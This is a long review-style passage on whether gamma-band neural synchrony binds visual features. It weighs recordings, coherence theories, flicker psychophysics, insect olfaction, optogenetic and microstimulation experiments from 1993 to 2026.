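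The model predicts when two neurons should synchronize. Suppose one neuron prefers figures to the right of its edge, and another, farther right, prefers figures to the left of its edge. A square between the two edges suits both neurons, so they should receive feedback from the same grouping cells, and the shared spikes should make them fire together. Their synchrony should be weaker when the edges belong to different objects. A pair of neurons should not show this effect at all if no single object could lie on the preferred side of both.

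Von der Heydt reports that the recordings matched these predictions, even for neurons far apart in the cortex. This is better evidence than a general rise in synchrony, because the model predicted in advance which pairs would synchronise and which would not. It is also a clear exception to the negative results from textures and curves.

The spikes matched only to within tens of milliseconds, according to *Disinhibitory circuit mediated by connections from vasoactive intestinal polypeptide to somatostatin interneurons*, which presents a model of the effect. This synchrony was looser than the kind von der Malsburg and Singer had proposed. It also fell when the monkey attended to the object, which fits poorly with Crick and Koch's original idea that attention binds features by synchronising their neurons.

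In the grouping-cell model, synchrony results from shared feedback and need not be a signal itself. The grouping cells identify the object, and their feedback changes the firing rates of the edge neurons. Synchrony could therefore help experimenters detect grouping even if the brain does not use it. *Analysis of spiking synchrony in visual cortex* (Wagatsuma, Hu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same feedback as a possible mechanism for attention to objects.

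Border ownership also complicates the claim that firing rates can mark only one group. When three figures were on the screen, the neurons signalled ownership for all three, and attention strengthened the signal only slightly. Different neurons represent the two possible owners of each edge, so several figures can be organised at once without a timing code. This grouping seems to be early and fairly fixed. Roelfsema's limit applies to the flexible grouping needed for an unfamiliar curve, and he accepts that many hard-wired groupings can exist alongside it.

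### Why the results disagree

The opposed results came from different animals, areas and stimuli.

| Study | Animal and area | Did the synchrony of spikes follow grouping? |
|---|---|---|
| Kreiter and Singer | Awake monkey, MT | Yes, with one bar against two |
| Castelo-Branco and colleagues | Anaesthetised cat, area 18 and a motion area | Yes, in pairs with different preferences |
| Thiele and Stoner | Awake monkey, MT | No consistent relation |
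| Palanca and DeAngelis | Awake monkey, MT | Very little |
| Lamme and Spekreijse | Monkey, V1 | No systematic relation |
| Roelfsema, Lamme and Spekreijse | Awake monkey, V1 | No |
| Lima and colleagues | Awake monkey, V1 | No |
| Martin and von der Heydt | Awake monkey, early visual areas | Yes, within tens of milliseconds |

Anaesthesia could have biased the early evidence towards synchrony. Lamme's group found that the extra firing for a figure, the rival signal to synchrony, disappears under anaesthesia, so recordings from anaesthetised cats were poorly suited to detecting it. But anaesthesia cannot explain the whole pattern, because Kreiter and Singer found the synchrony effect in awake monkeys.

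Differences between species do not explain everything either. In addition to the macaque result, *Oscillatory Firing and Interneuronal Correlations in Squirrel Monkey Striate Cortex* (Livingstone, 1996) reported that correlations between V1 cells were often stronger when a single contour stimulated both. Gamma does vary between species, though. *Gamma rhythms in the visual cortex* (Han, Shapley and Xing, 2021) describes two gamma rhythms in cats, one from the cortex and one from deeper in the brain, while in macaques the rhythm produced by visual stimuli seems to arise in the cortex. If synchrony binds features in cats but not in monkeys, it is not the general solution its supporters proposed.

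The choice of cells probably matters more. Roelfsema notes that gamma synchrony falls to zero between neurons more than a few millimetres apart, so experiments are more likely to find it between nearby cells with overlapping receptive fields than between distant cells. Yet the parts of a large object can activate points several centimetres apart in human V1. Synchrony between areas is also weak. In one study, spikes in V1 and V2 synchronised only if the cells' receptive fields overlapped, and the V2 spikes came about 3 milliseconds later. Neurons in opposite hemispheres of the cat brain can synchronise despite the distance, but binding would need such long-range synchrony wherever an object appeared.

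Differences in the stimulus are the other likely cause. One bar and two bars differ inside the receptive fields, and adding a second grating weakens gamma even when the first is unchanged. Palanca and DeAngelis provide the most direct evidence: the effect in their field potentials shrank when they removed local differences but kept the grouping.

This explanation works less well for the plaids, where Castelo-Branco's group changed little more than the brightness of the crossings. Thiele and Stoner used the same kind of stimulus and found no consistent effect, but their study differed in the species, the state of the animal and the brain area recorded, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible.

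## 2005 to 2025: what produces gamma and how the hypothesis changed

Research on how the cortex produces gamma helps explain why the grouping experiments disagreed. The rhythm depends heavily on details of the picture, such as contrast and regularity, that often have little to do with which parts belong to one object. Supporters of synchrony responded with several new hypotheses, and in most of them gamma no longer binds features.

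### How a local circuit makes a rhythm

Gamma arises in small circuits of excitatory cells and fast-firing inhibitory cells. A stimulus makes the excitatory cells fire, which excites the inhibitory cells, and these silence the whole group a few milliseconds later. As the inhibition fades, many excitatory cells recover at about the same time and fire together, restarting the cycle.

Suppose the inhibition begins at 8 times the strength of the excitatory drive and decays with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The excitatory cells can fire again once the inhibition has fallen to the level of the drive, which takes

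t = 10 · ln 8 ≈ 21 milliseconds

If the inhibitory cells take another 4 milliseconds to respond, each cycle lasts about 25 milliseconds, so the rhythm runs at 40 cycles a second. If the drive rises by half and the inhibition starts at the same level, the wait shrinks to about 17 milliseconds and the rhythm speeds up to about 48 cycles a second. In this simple circuit, a stronger stimulus produces a faster rhythm.

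Besosa, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral dependence as a framework for neural coordination*, note that even slices of hippocampus produce gamma through their local circuitry alone. They argue that if the local drive sets gamma's frequency, the brain cannot also use that frequency as an independent channel for sending information. But knowing how a rhythm arises does not settle whether other neurons use it. For example, cells with their own built-in rhythm help to time movements, and nobody disputes that those rhythms have a function. It is more useful to ask whether a rhythm with gamma's properties could bind features.

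### Contrast, noise and photographs

In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell reported that gamma frequency in V1 of awake macaques rose steadily with the stimulus's contrast. When contrast varied across a large stimulus, sites only 0.4 millimetres apart had different frequencies. Two groups of neurons oscillating at 40 and 45 cycles a second drift through every timing relation five times a second, so they can't stay synchronized unless they influence each other. Shading and texture make contrast vary across most real objects, and Ray and Maunsell concluded that gamma was a poor candidate for binding, at least in V1.

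A year later Samuel Burns, Dajun Xing and Robert Shapley asked whether gamma in V1 keeps time like a clock, whose current phase predicts its phase many cycles later. Random noise filtered to the gamma range can also contain bursts that look rhythmic, but their phase soon becomes unpredictable. Burns and his colleagues could not distinguish gamma bursts in macaque field potentials from bursts in filtered noise. *Distributed and dynamical communication* likewise describes gamma as regular and sustained only in averages over many trials.

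The result counts against any theory in which neurons take their timing from a steady clock. Binding by synchrony doesn't need a steady clock, because neurons that share an irregular rhythm can still fire together.

In 2015 Dora Hermes and her colleagues described recordings from electrodes on the visual cortex of human patients. Gratings produced strong gamma, but many photographs produced little or none, and the researchers concluded that people do not need gamma to see. Nicolas Brunet and Pascal Fries later reanalysed the same recordings and found stronger gamma for images with more structure. They also pointed to earlier work in which monkeys had abundant gamma while looking freely at natural images.

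The reanalysis showed that gamma varies with the content of photographs, but it did not explain how people see those that produce almost no gamma. Surface electrodes might miss a weak rhythm in a small group of cells, so the recordings do not prove that gamma was absent, but they make it hard to argue that strong, widespread gamma is necessary for seeing objects.

Roelfsema also argues that if gamma matters for perception, stimuli that produce a lot of it, such as gratings and red surfaces, should have some special status in perception. He knows of no evidence that they do. These results, along with the finding that gamma synchrony fades within a few millimetres, made gamma look like a by-product of local circuits.

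### Communication through coherence

In 2005 Fries proposed a different role for gamma, called communication through coherence. A group of neurons responds well to input at some moments and poorly at others because of the cycle of excitation and inhibition. Suppose a receiving group responds only during a 5-millisecond window in each 25-millisecond cycle. If one sending group's spikes always arrive in that window, they all have an effect, but only a fifth of the spikes arrive in the window from a second group that fires just as often with unrelated timing. The receiving group can therefore respond mainly to one sender by aligning its rhythm with that sender's, without changing the connections between them.

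This hypothesis explains how one brain area comes to influence another, especially when an animal attends to one of several stimuli. It no longer includes the idea that synchrony marks which features belong together, but it still requires later neurons to be sensitive to the timing of their inputs.

Fries (2015), in *Rhythms for Cognition*, added that an attended stimulus produces stronger and faster gamma, which sets the rhythm of the receiving neurons. Each cycle has a short period of excitation, when the attended signal gets through, and a longer period of inhibition that blocks competing signals. Slower rhythms of 8 to 20 cycles a second, mostly from higher areas, control gamma. Attention samples the scene 7 or 8 times a second.

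Fries and his colleagues also revised the hypothesis to account for delays between areas. According to *Communication through coherence with inter-areal delays* (2015), the original version held that two areas communicate in both directions through synchrony with no lag. Recordings showed a lag between gamma in different areas, so the revised version treats each direction as a separate channel with its own delay. It no longer needed the zero-lag synchrony that had impressed people in the cat recordings.

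### Whether coherence causes communication

Much of the evidence for communication through coherence came from field potentials. For example, gamma coherence between V1 and V4 increases when a monkey attends to a stimulus. The Max Planck Society's *Coherence turned upside down* describes another explanation, which Marius Schneider, Martin Vinck and their colleagues offered in 2021. They proposed that coherence results from communication and is not a condition for it.

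Field potentials mainly reflect currents at synapses, including those produced by spikes from other areas. The sender's rhythm therefore shows up in the receiver's field potential even if the receiving neurons do not respond to it. In a simplified case, let P₁ be the strength (power) of the sender's signal at some frequency, P₂ the power of unrelated activity in the receiver, and w the strength of the connection. The squared coherence between the two areas is

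C² = w²P₁ / (w²P₁ + P₂)

If w = 0.3, P₂ = 1, and the sender's power is 10 at 40 Hz and 1 at other frequencies, the squared coherence is 0.47 at 40 Hz and 0.08 elsewhere. An experimenter would see a clear gamma peak in the coherence, although the receiver has no gamma rhythm of its own and its neurons may not have fired any extra spikes.

Schneider and Vinck applied their theory to existing data and to new recordings from mice and macaques. They found that the sending area largely determines coherence, and that coherence is a poor indicator of whether the receiver has processed the signal. *Attentional modulation of inter-areal coherence explained by frequency shifts* (Dowdall, Schneider and Vinck, 2023) extended the argument to attention, which changes the frequency of gamma in V1. In their computer model, the sender's peak frequency largely determined how much coherence changed. Increased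 coherence during attention is therefore weak evidence that the brain uses coherence to select what to attend to.

Roelfsema raises two further problems, the first of which is delay. If each stage of processing adds 3 milliseconds, a signal that passes through four stages arrives 12 milliseconds late, almost half a gamma cycle. Signals that pass through different numbers of stages would therefore arrive at different points in the receiver's cycle, and separate channels for the two directions would not fix this.

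The other problem is that, in one experiment, gamma phase had only a small effect on how accurately remembered items could be identified from neural activity. Markus Siegel and his colleagues recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that were remembering two items. They could identify the items about 7 per cent more accurately from activity at the best phase of the gamma cycle than at the worst, and the best phases for the two items were about 5 milliseconds apart. These differences seem to support the hypothesis, but accuracy for both items stayed above 90 per cent of its maximum at every phase. If the brain used phase to keep the items separate, each should have been much harder to identify at the wrong phase.

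None of this rules out a causal role for coherence. Input from one area could create coherence and also make the next input more effective. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* notes that definitive causal evidence is still missing. More recently, Madan Mohan, Varley and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating oscillatory mechanisms underlying flexible neural communication in the human brain* that a lack of empirical validation, especially at the whole-brain scale, had held back agreement.

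### Gamma as a sign of predictable input

In 2016, Vinck and Conrado Bosman proposed that gamma reflects how well a neuron's input can be predicted from the surrounding image. In the middle of a blue wall, for example, each neuron's receptive field contains the same blue as its surroundings. Neurons there should fire slowly because their input is redundant, but they should synchronize strongly at gamma frequencies. Other researchers proposed that gamma carries prediction errors, which are signals that the input differs from what the brain expected. They predicted that a mismatch between a receptive field and its surroundings would raise both firing rates and gamma.

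*Surface color and predictability determine contextual modulation of V1 firing* (Peter, Uran and colleagues, 2019) tested these opposite predictions in two macaques. The monkeys viewed uniform discs 6 degrees of visual angle across, far larger than the receptive fields at the V1 recording sites. Coloured discs produced stronger gamma than black or white ones at 45 of 46 sites, while average firing fell below its level before the disc appeared. When the centre of the disc had a different colour from the rest, gamma fell sharply and firing rates rose, as Vinck and Bosman had predicted. The gamma results were much the same after the researchers removed the 100 milliseconds following each microsaccade, so these tiny eye movements did not explain the effect of the uniform discs.

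*Aligning evidence for the genesis of visual gamma oscillations* (Foster and Bartoli, 2022) describes a later experiment in which Vinay Shirhatti and his colleagues introduced small breaks between the part of a grating inside a receptive field and the part around it. They inserted a thin ring, or shifted the angle, position or contrast of the stripes. Each break greatly weakened gamma and raised average firing by a smaller amount. Foster and Bartoli suggest that gamma may help the brain process redundant patterns efficiently, and may not be a general way of coordinating visual circuits.

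This account explains several earlier results. A long bar is more predictable than two short ones, and adding a second grating makes each receptive field's contents harder to predict from its surroundings, whether or not the two gratings look like one surface. The account also keeps part of the original hypothesis, because neurons should synchronise when their inputs can be predicted from one another, as inputs from the same surface often can.

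But the parts of one object are not always predictable from one another. People see a red mug with a white handle as one object, even though the colour changes suddenly where the handle meets the mug. If gamma follows predictability, it should weaken at that boundary, which would make it an unreliable sign that the handle belongs to the mug.

### Rhythms that lock at different speeds

Other researchers argued that differences in frequency could be useful. *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1* (Lowet, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) treats nearby groups of neurons as oscillators that weakly influence each other. It compares two such groups to cyclists on a circular track. The slower cyclist speeds up in the slipstream of the faster one, so the two spend more time close together than they would by chance, even if the faster one eventually gets away.

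The theory describes this with a single equation for the phase difference θ between two rhythms:

dθ/dt = Δω + ε · G(θ) + η

Here Δω is the difference between their natural frequencies, ε is the strength of their influence on each other, G describes how that influence depends on θ, and η is random noise. If the influence is weak compared with the difference in frequency, the phase difference between the rhythms changes steadily. As the influence grows, the rhythms spend more time near a preferred phase difference.

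Lowet's team showed two macaques gratings whose contrast varied across the screen, and recorded from V1 sites 1 to 6 millimetres apart. As in Ray and Maunsell's experiment, higher contrast produced faster gamma. Three examples from Lowet's team show how distance and frequency affected phase locking, again measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distance between sites | Average frequency difference (cycles per second) | Variation around the average (cycles per second) | Phase locking |
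|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 mm | 5.0 | ±1.0 | 0.11 |
| About 2.5 mm | 4.8 | ±1.8 | 0.32 |
| About 2.5 mm | 2.8 | ±1.8 | 0.51 |

In the first example, the phase difference completed a cycle every 200 milliseconds on average, but changed more slowly near the preferred phase. In the second, the sites were closer and influenced each other more, so their rhythms locked better despite a similar difference in frequency. Locking improved further when the two sites received equal contrast. The same pattern held across more than 1,600 pairs of recording contacts.

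This partly answers Ray and Maunsell, because rhythms with different average frequencies can still synchronise some of the time. Locking that depends predictably on contrast and distance could even carry information about the image. But in the first example, locking was only 0.11 at 5 millimetres, which supports the objection that gamma synchrony is too local to bind large objects. The experiment also did not show that the brain uses the locking, because the monkeys only had to keep looking at a spot.

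### Singer and Roelfsema

By 2021 Singer no longer relied on sustained oscillations. In *Recurrent dynamics in the cerebral cortex*, he wrote that researchers had often treated synchrony and gamma as the same thing because bars and gratings, the simple stimuli used in early experiments, produce both together. He argued that oscillations in themselves "likely convey no information", although they help to coordinate spikes. He instead emphasized how often neurons fire and how precisely their spikes are timed relative to one another. In awake animals, synchrony comes in short bouts at irregular intervals, and any oscillation lasts only a few cycles.

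Drawing on the work with coloured surfaces, Singer also proposed that synchrony and firing rate have complementary roles, with synchronous spikes marking features that fit what the brain has learned to expect and high firing rates marking surprises. In one experiment he describes, natural scenes produced stronger bursts of gamma than scrambled versions of the same scenes, and a computer could identify the natural scenes more accurately from the neural activity, although firing rates were the same. In another, monkeys watched a series of identical gratings and knew which one might change and earn them a reward. Gamma power was several hundred times higher for that grating, although firing rates were similar.

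These results are good evidence that gamma does not simply reflect firing rate or the picture on the screen. Neither experiment tested which features the animals grouped together.

Singer had also answered the objection that something must read out the synchrony. He argued in *Cortical Dynamics* that no single neuron has to detect the whole assembly of neurons representing an object, because a synchronous group at one stage can activate a corresponding group at the next, all the way to the muscles. This still requires neurons at every stage to be sensitive to timing.

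Roelfsema concluded the opposite in 2023, that synchrony is unrelated to binding. He cited the short range of gamma synchrony and the negative results from grouping experiments. He also cited experiments that used light to control spike timing, which suggested to him that synchrony does not make neurons more effective.

Despite their different conclusions, neither Roelfsema nor Singer thinks a sustained gamma rhythm is itself the code. They disagree mainly about what the negative results from V1 mean. Roelfsema considers the curve-tracing experiment a direct test, which the synchrony hypothesis failed. Singer replies that V1 neurons represent only simple features, so we should not expect synchrony there to link every neuron that responds to an object. He thinks an object's attributes are bound in higher areas, and cites one study in support.

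Singer's reply is particularly weak for curve tracing, because he still gives V1 a role in grouping contours, and the monkeys had to group continuous, connected pieces of contour. If synchrony in V1 does not distinguish one such curve from another, it is unclear which kind of grouping it supports. Roelfsema's verdict is well supported for gamma in V1 but less secure for brief synchrony in higher areas, because the grouping experiments recorded mostly from early and middle visual areas.

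### Learning from a failed prediction

Changing a hypothesis after a bad result is normal in science, and it is an improvement if the change drops the part that failed and makes new predictions that could also fail. Vinck and Bosman's proposal is a good example, because it and a rival theory predicted opposite effects of a colour mismatch. Lowet's team also risked being wrong by predicting how phase locking would change with contrast and distance.

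The revision of communication through coherence is a more mixed case. Allowing for delays made the hypothesis fit the recordings, but also made it harder to refute, because it now accepts any consistent lag instead of requiring zero lag. It would be easier to test if it specified the lag in advance, for example from the time signals take to travel between two areas.

Singer's revision dropped a claim that recordings from awake animals had contradicted, but it also made binding by synchrony harder to test. The synchronous events may be brief, come at irregular times and have no detectable rhythm. Singer adds that very widespread synchrony can block signals by exciting inhibitory neurons in the next area, so synchrony might either help or hinder transmission. With this much freedom, researchers could easily find an effect by chance. If they looked for extra synchrony in 20 independent time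 windows, and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A fair test would need to specify the brain area, task, time window and required precision before anyone looked at the data.

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published an adversarial collaboration on consciousness, a study in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. One theory, integrated information theory, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a network affect one another, and it predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The other, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it widely available, with the front of the cortex playing a major part. It predicted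 a burst of activity there when the image disappeared.

The team studied 256 people using brain scans, magnetic recordings and electrodes inside the skull. They did not find the sustained synchrony that integrated information theory had predicted, and the burst predicted for when the image disappeared was also generally missing. Gaps in the electrode coverage could have hidden some synchrony. But because the prediction of sustained synchrony was on record, its supporters could not later say they had expected only brief events.

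The study did not test binding by synchrony. Participants saw clearly visible faces, objects and letters one at a time, so they could not mix up the features of two objects. A similar study of binding would need to show at least two objects with features that could be swapped. Researchers would also need to agree in advance on which neurons should synchronise when people pair the features correctly and when they make a mistake.

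## 1993 to 2026: experiments that changed the timing of signals

An ideal test would shift only the timing of spikes and see whether grouping changes. The experiments that come closest each do only part of this. Researchers have changed the timing of pictures, blocked synchrony with a drug, imposed rhythms with light and added spikes to a working brain.

### Flickering displays

The easiest way to change neural timing in people is to flicker a picture, because neurons in V1 can fire in step with flicker of up to about 100 cycles a second. If the brain treats synchrony as a sign of grouping, people should tend to group the parts of a display that flicker together. Parton, Donner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceptual grouping based on temporal structure*, trace this reasoning to work that Manfred Fahle published in 1993. They also point out that flicker can test whether the brain responds to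 synchrony, but not whether the brain produces synchrony when a person views an ordinary, steady object.

Early results went against the hypothesis. Fahle and Koch (1995), in *Spatial displacement, but not temporal asynchrony, destroys figural binding*, changed either where or when an object's parts appeared and measured how strongly the object stood out. Very small shifts in position had a significant effect, but large delays did not. Koch and Crick had proposed five years earlier that synchronous firing binds an object's features.

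Kiper, Gegenfurtner and Movshon (1996), in *Cortical oscillatory responses do not affect visual segmentation*, showed people a texture of short flickering bars. The bars in one region had a different angle from the rest, and people had to report which way the region was oriented. The angles stayed the same while the timing of the flicker varied. In some conditions the region's bars flickered together and out of step with the background, and in others every bar flickered with random timing. The timing did not affect performance in this task or in a second one on grouping. Movshon later co-wrote the 1999 critique of synchrony.

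In *Visual synchrony affects binding and segmentation in perception*, Usher and Donnelly (1998) found the opposite. One of their displays was a grid of evenly spaced dots, which people can see as either rows or columns. They showed alternate rows, or alternate columns, in successive frames of about 16 milliseconds each. The grid looked steady, but people tended to group the dots that appeared at the same time. The spacing never changed, so it could not explain the effect. Usher and Donnelly concluded that synchronous neural activity had caused the grouping.

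Parton's team, which included Usher and Donnelly, tested whether people might have caught sight of a single frame, in which the rows or columns are obvious, by measuring whether they could detect the flicker at all. At 37.5 cycles a second, one observer could not reliably detect it at any of four contrasts, yet identified the rows or columns correctly on 79 to 91 per cent of trials. The other was at chance for flicker at the lowest contrast but scored 74 per cent for grouping. Only two people took part in this version, both of them authors, but in a second version with five observers, grouping also needed less contrast than flicker detection.

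The start and end of the display posed another problem. Steven Dakin and Peter Bex had studied a task in which people look for a path among scattered elements, and found that the benefit of synchrony largely disappeared without an abrupt start and end. Parton's team therefore hid the first and last frames of the dot display behind scrambled dots, or faded the display in and out over 166 milliseconds. Performance fell substantially but generally stayed above chance, so much of the original effect must have come from the moments when the dots appeared or disappeared. Such an effect would still require neurons to be sensitive to timing, but it would not require a synchrony tag that lasts as long as the object is in view.

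The timing of changes on a screen can also create visible differences in contrast. Farid and Adelson (2001) analysed a display in which every dot moved back and forth, and all the dots in a central rectangle reversed at the same moments. The visual system averages light over several frames. If the central dots happen to reverse on every frame while the surrounding dots keep moving in one direction, this averaging gives the two regions different contrasts. People could then find the rectangle without detecting any synchrony.

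Kandil and Fahle (2001) removed such differences in brightness and motion. People could still separate a figure from its background using delays as short as about 10 milliseconds. This is good evidence that people can use timing alone, although Kandil and Fahle noted that some models of binding need timing almost ten times as precise.

One explanation for the conflicting results is that timing helps mainly when other cues are weak. In *Temporal synchrony is an effective cue for grouping and segmentation* (2016), Rideaux, Badcock and colleagues noted that shape and layout tend to outweigh timing in static displays. Kiper's region was already visible from the angles of its bars, whereas Usher and Donnelly's dots had no other cue favoring rows over columns. Rideaux's team used 172 drifting striped patches with random orientations. Some of the patches moved consistently with one overall direction,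 and people needed fewer of these to identify that direction when their stripes all jumped at the same moment. On average, the patches stayed grouped for about 200 milliseconds.

These results suggest that people can use timing to group things much as they use colour or alignment. That is a weaker claim than binding by synchrony. If the brain represented every grouping by synchrony, misleading flicker should interfere with strong groupings as well as ambiguous ones, provided that it changed the timing of the relevant spikes.

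*Does visual flicker phase at gamma frequency modulate neural signal propagation* (Bauer, Akam and colleagues, 2012) describes two tasks in which the flicker gave people no clue to the answer. In the first, twelve people looked for a faint striped patch between two stronger ones. Stronger patches in line with the faint one make it easier to see, and this benefit should grow if their signals reach the same neurons together. The patches flickered at 60 cycles a second, either in step or half a cycle apart, and the difference in timing did not change the benefit.

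In the second task, people judged the tilt of a patch near two distractors, which made the judgement harder. If the brain separates signals by their timing, flickering the distractors out of step with the target should have helped, but it did not. Both tasks measured how one signal affects another, so they are more directly relevant to communication through coherence, the idea that aligned rhythms help brain areas influence each other, than to binding.

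### Why flicker is an imperfect test

The timing of a picture is not the same as the timing of spikes. Suppose neurons respond to each flash with random delays that have a standard deviation of σ. If f is the flicker's frequency, the fraction of the rhythm that survives in their combined activity is

A = exp(−(2πfσ)² / 2)

If σ is 5 milliseconds, 64 per cent of the rhythm survives at 30 cycles a second but only 17 per cent at 60. A visual area whose delays varied this much would still receive a useful trace of Usher and Donnelly's flicker, but little of the flicker Bauer's team used. V1 can follow faster flicker, so the extra variability would have to arise at later stages. This could explain some of the disagreement but not all of it, because the displays also differed in other ways.

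Bauer's team also cautioned that the rhythm flicker imposes may involve different neurons from the brain's own gamma, or may even counteract it. Flicker results, whether positive or negative, are therefore weak evidence about whether the brain uses its own synchrony to group ordinary objects.

### Desynchronising odour neurons in honeybees

Drugs can change synchrony more directly. An odour makes neurons in a honeybee's antennal lobe, the first stage of smell processing in its brain, fire in synchrony about 30 times a second. In 1997 Mark Stopfer, Gilles Laurent and their colleagues applied the drug picrotoxin, which blocks the fast inhibition needed for this synchrony.

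The researchers trained bees to extend their mouthparts in response to an odour paired with sugar water, and then tested them with other odours. Untreated bees could distinguish the trained odour from both a chemically similar one and a very different one. Treated bees still learned the odour and distinguished it from the very different one, but they confused it with the similar one.

This pattern is more informative than a general decline would have been, because if the drug had stopped the bees from smelling, learning or moving properly, they should have failed both comparisons. Fine discrimination seems to depend on something the drug disrupted, and synchrony is a good candidate.

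However, blocking inhibition could have changed more than timing. The main evidence that individual neurons kept their slower firing patterns came from earlier experiments in locusts, so applying it to the bees requires assuming that the two insects respond to the drug in the same way.

In 1998, Katrina MacLeod, Alex Bäcker and Laurent studied neurons at a later stage of the locust's odour pathway. When they desynchronised the odour neurons that come earlier, these later neurons became less selective about which odours they responded to. The result answers one of the main objections to synchrony codes, at least in an insect, because it identifies neurons that respond differently when their inputs lose synchrony.

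Neither experiment tested binding. The bees smelled one odour at a time and had to tell it from another, so they never had to work out which features belonged to which odour. The work is good evidence that a nervous system can use synchrony, but it does not show that mammals use it to bind visual features.

### Inducing gamma in mice

In 2009 two groups used optogenetics to test how gamma arises and whether it affects the signals that neurons pass on. The method makes chosen neurons produce light-sensitive proteins so that researchers can switch them on or off with light.

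Jessica Cardin and her colleagues flashed light at a range of frequencies onto the part of the mouse cortex that responds to whiskers, activating either fast-firing inhibitory cells or excitatory cells. Activating the inhibitory cells strengthened rhythms in the gamma range, while activating the excitatory cells strengthened only slower rhythms. Recordings and models had suggested that inhibitory cells play a role in gamma rhythms, and this experiment provided direct evidence for it.

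The team then imposed a rhythm of 40 cycles a second and moved a whisker in the same way at different points in the cycle. The size and precision of the neurons' response depended on when in the cycle the signal arrived. This supports a central assumption of communication through coherence.

Vikaas Sohal and his colleagues found that using light to suppress the same general class of inhibitory cells weakened gamma, and that driving these cells was enough to produce it. The researchers also compared excitatory inputs with and without a gamma rhythm, and found that the rhythm helped neurons transmit information about the strength of their input.

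These experiments established causes within the circuit but did not show that gamma affects perception. Neither team gave the mice a perceptual task, and the mice in Cardin's experiment were under anaesthesia. The imposed rhythm may also have been more regular than natural gamma.

### The same spikes, packed together or spread out

In 2014 Mark Histed and John Maunsell tested whether synchronous spikes have a stronger effect on behaviour. They trained mice to respond when light activated excitatory neurons in the visual cortex. Some pulses lasted only a few milliseconds and produced a tight group of spikes, while others spread the spikes over as much as 100 milliseconds. Using recordings from the neurons, they compared pulses that added the same total number of spikes.

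The mice detected a given number of extra spikes equally well however the spikes were spaced. Delivering the light in pulses at gamma frequencies did not improve detection. Histed and Maunsell concluded that the mice had in effect added up the extra spikes over about 100 milliseconds.

The result is more surprising because the extra activity was small. Firing rose by an average of about 1.1 spikes a second over 100 milliseconds, or roughly one extra spike for every nine neurons. If a later neuron had 1,000 inputs that each normally fired 10 times a second, and every input rose by this average, it would receive about 110 extra spikes. These would add to a background of about 1,000 spikes if they were spread over 100 milliseconds, but only about 50 if they were packed into 5 milliseconds. A neuron that detected coincidences should have detected the packed spikes much more easily.

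This is strong evidence that synchrony does not automatically make spikes more effective, but weaker evidence about binding, because the mice only had to notice that something had happened. The light also activated a mixture of neurons that might never work together in normal vision. If the brain has cells that detect synchrony among particular groups of neurons, those cells may not respond to an arbitrary mixture.

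### Silencing late activity

Lisa Kirchberger, Roelfsema and their colleagues (2021) tested whether separating a figure from its background depends on late activity in V1. Mice indicated whether a figure was on the left or the right. In the easier version of the task, the figure was a striped patch on a plain grey background. In the harder version, the background was also striped, and the figure differed only in the angle or position of its stripes.

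The researchers let V1 produce its first response to the picture, then silenced V1 with light after various delays. The picture and the early response were therefore the same whether or not silencing followed. Late silencing made the mice worse at finding a figure on a striped background, but they could still detect a striped patch on grey. So the late activity was important for separating a figure from its background, not for seeing in general.

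V1 neurons normally show extra firing for a figure. Silencing higher visual areas reduced this extra firing, which suggests that feedback from those areas helps create it. These findings support the account in which grouping develops through later changes in firing rate.

The silencing results do not rule out synchrony, because silencing a neuron removes both its firing rate and its spike timing, and so would also have destroyed any synchrony code carried by late spikes. The results favour binding by rate enhancement mainly because earlier recordings had linked figures more consistently to firing rate than to synchrony.

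### Single pulses and the gamma cycle

Drebitz, Rausch and Kreiter (2025), in *Gamma-band synchronization between neurons in the visual cortex is causal*, tested the effect of timing in two awake macaques performing a task. Kreiter had worked with Singer on the 1996 experiment with moving bars. In the new experiment, the macaques watched shapes that changed continuously. A cue indicated which shape to follow, and they had to release a lever when that shape returned to its original form. Two of the shapes fell within the receptive fields of the same V4 neurons, and the macaques had to attend to one and ignore the other.

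On two-thirds of trials, the researchers delivered a weak electrical pulse to V2, which sends signals to V4, during each cycle of shape changes. Each pulse made some V2 neurons fire together and sent V4 a brief burst of irrelevant spikes. The pulses were timed at random, and their strength did not depend on the gamma rhythm in V4. Across sessions with good enough performance, the pulses raised the median miss rate from 6.7 to 11.0 per cent in one monkey and from 4.3 to 6.9 per cent in the other.

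The researchers then sorted the trials by the phase of the V4 gamma rhythm just after the pulse. The monkeys missed the target on 31.9 per cent of trials at the most disruptive phase and 15 per cent at the least disruptive, compared with 12.5 per cent without a pulse. At the most disruptive phase, the pulses also delayed correct responses by about 45 milliseconds in one monkey and 70 in the other. At the least disruptive phase, the pulses had no significant effect on misses or reaction times.

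The neural recordings showed a similar pattern. V4 neurons produced extra spikes 10 to 15 milliseconds after a pulse, but only if its signal arrived during about a quarter of the gamma cycle, or about 4 milliseconds at 60 cycles a second. Pulses that arrived in the disruptive part of the cycle delayed the monkeys only when the pulses produced more V4 spikes than average.

Extra firing alone did not seem to explain the delay. In these pulse trials, the monkeys were about 56 milliseconds slower than in trials that had no pulse but a similarly high number of spikes at the same phase. Drebitz and colleagues suggest that the added spikes disrupted the pattern of activity that represented the shape.

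The researchers delivered the pulses at random times and worked out afterwards which gamma phase each one had met. Chance therefore assigned the phases, much as a coin toss assigns patients to treatments, so the experiment supports a causal claim about how an input's effect depends on when it arrives in the cycle. The experiment did not change the gamma rhythm itself or the natural synchrony between V2 and V4.

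The phase analysis used only sessions in which the monkeys missed more targets with pulses than without them, so the results may exaggerate the usual effect of such pulses. This criterion kept 16 of 17 sessions for one monkey but only 26 of 40 for the other. Further selection by gamma strength and electrode position left 36 recordings.

The researchers also used the data to pick the most and least disruptive phases, which would produce some difference even if phase had no effect. Their comparison with 10,000 shuffled versions of the data accounts for this. Only about 0.2 per cent of the shuffled versions showed a difference as large as the real one.

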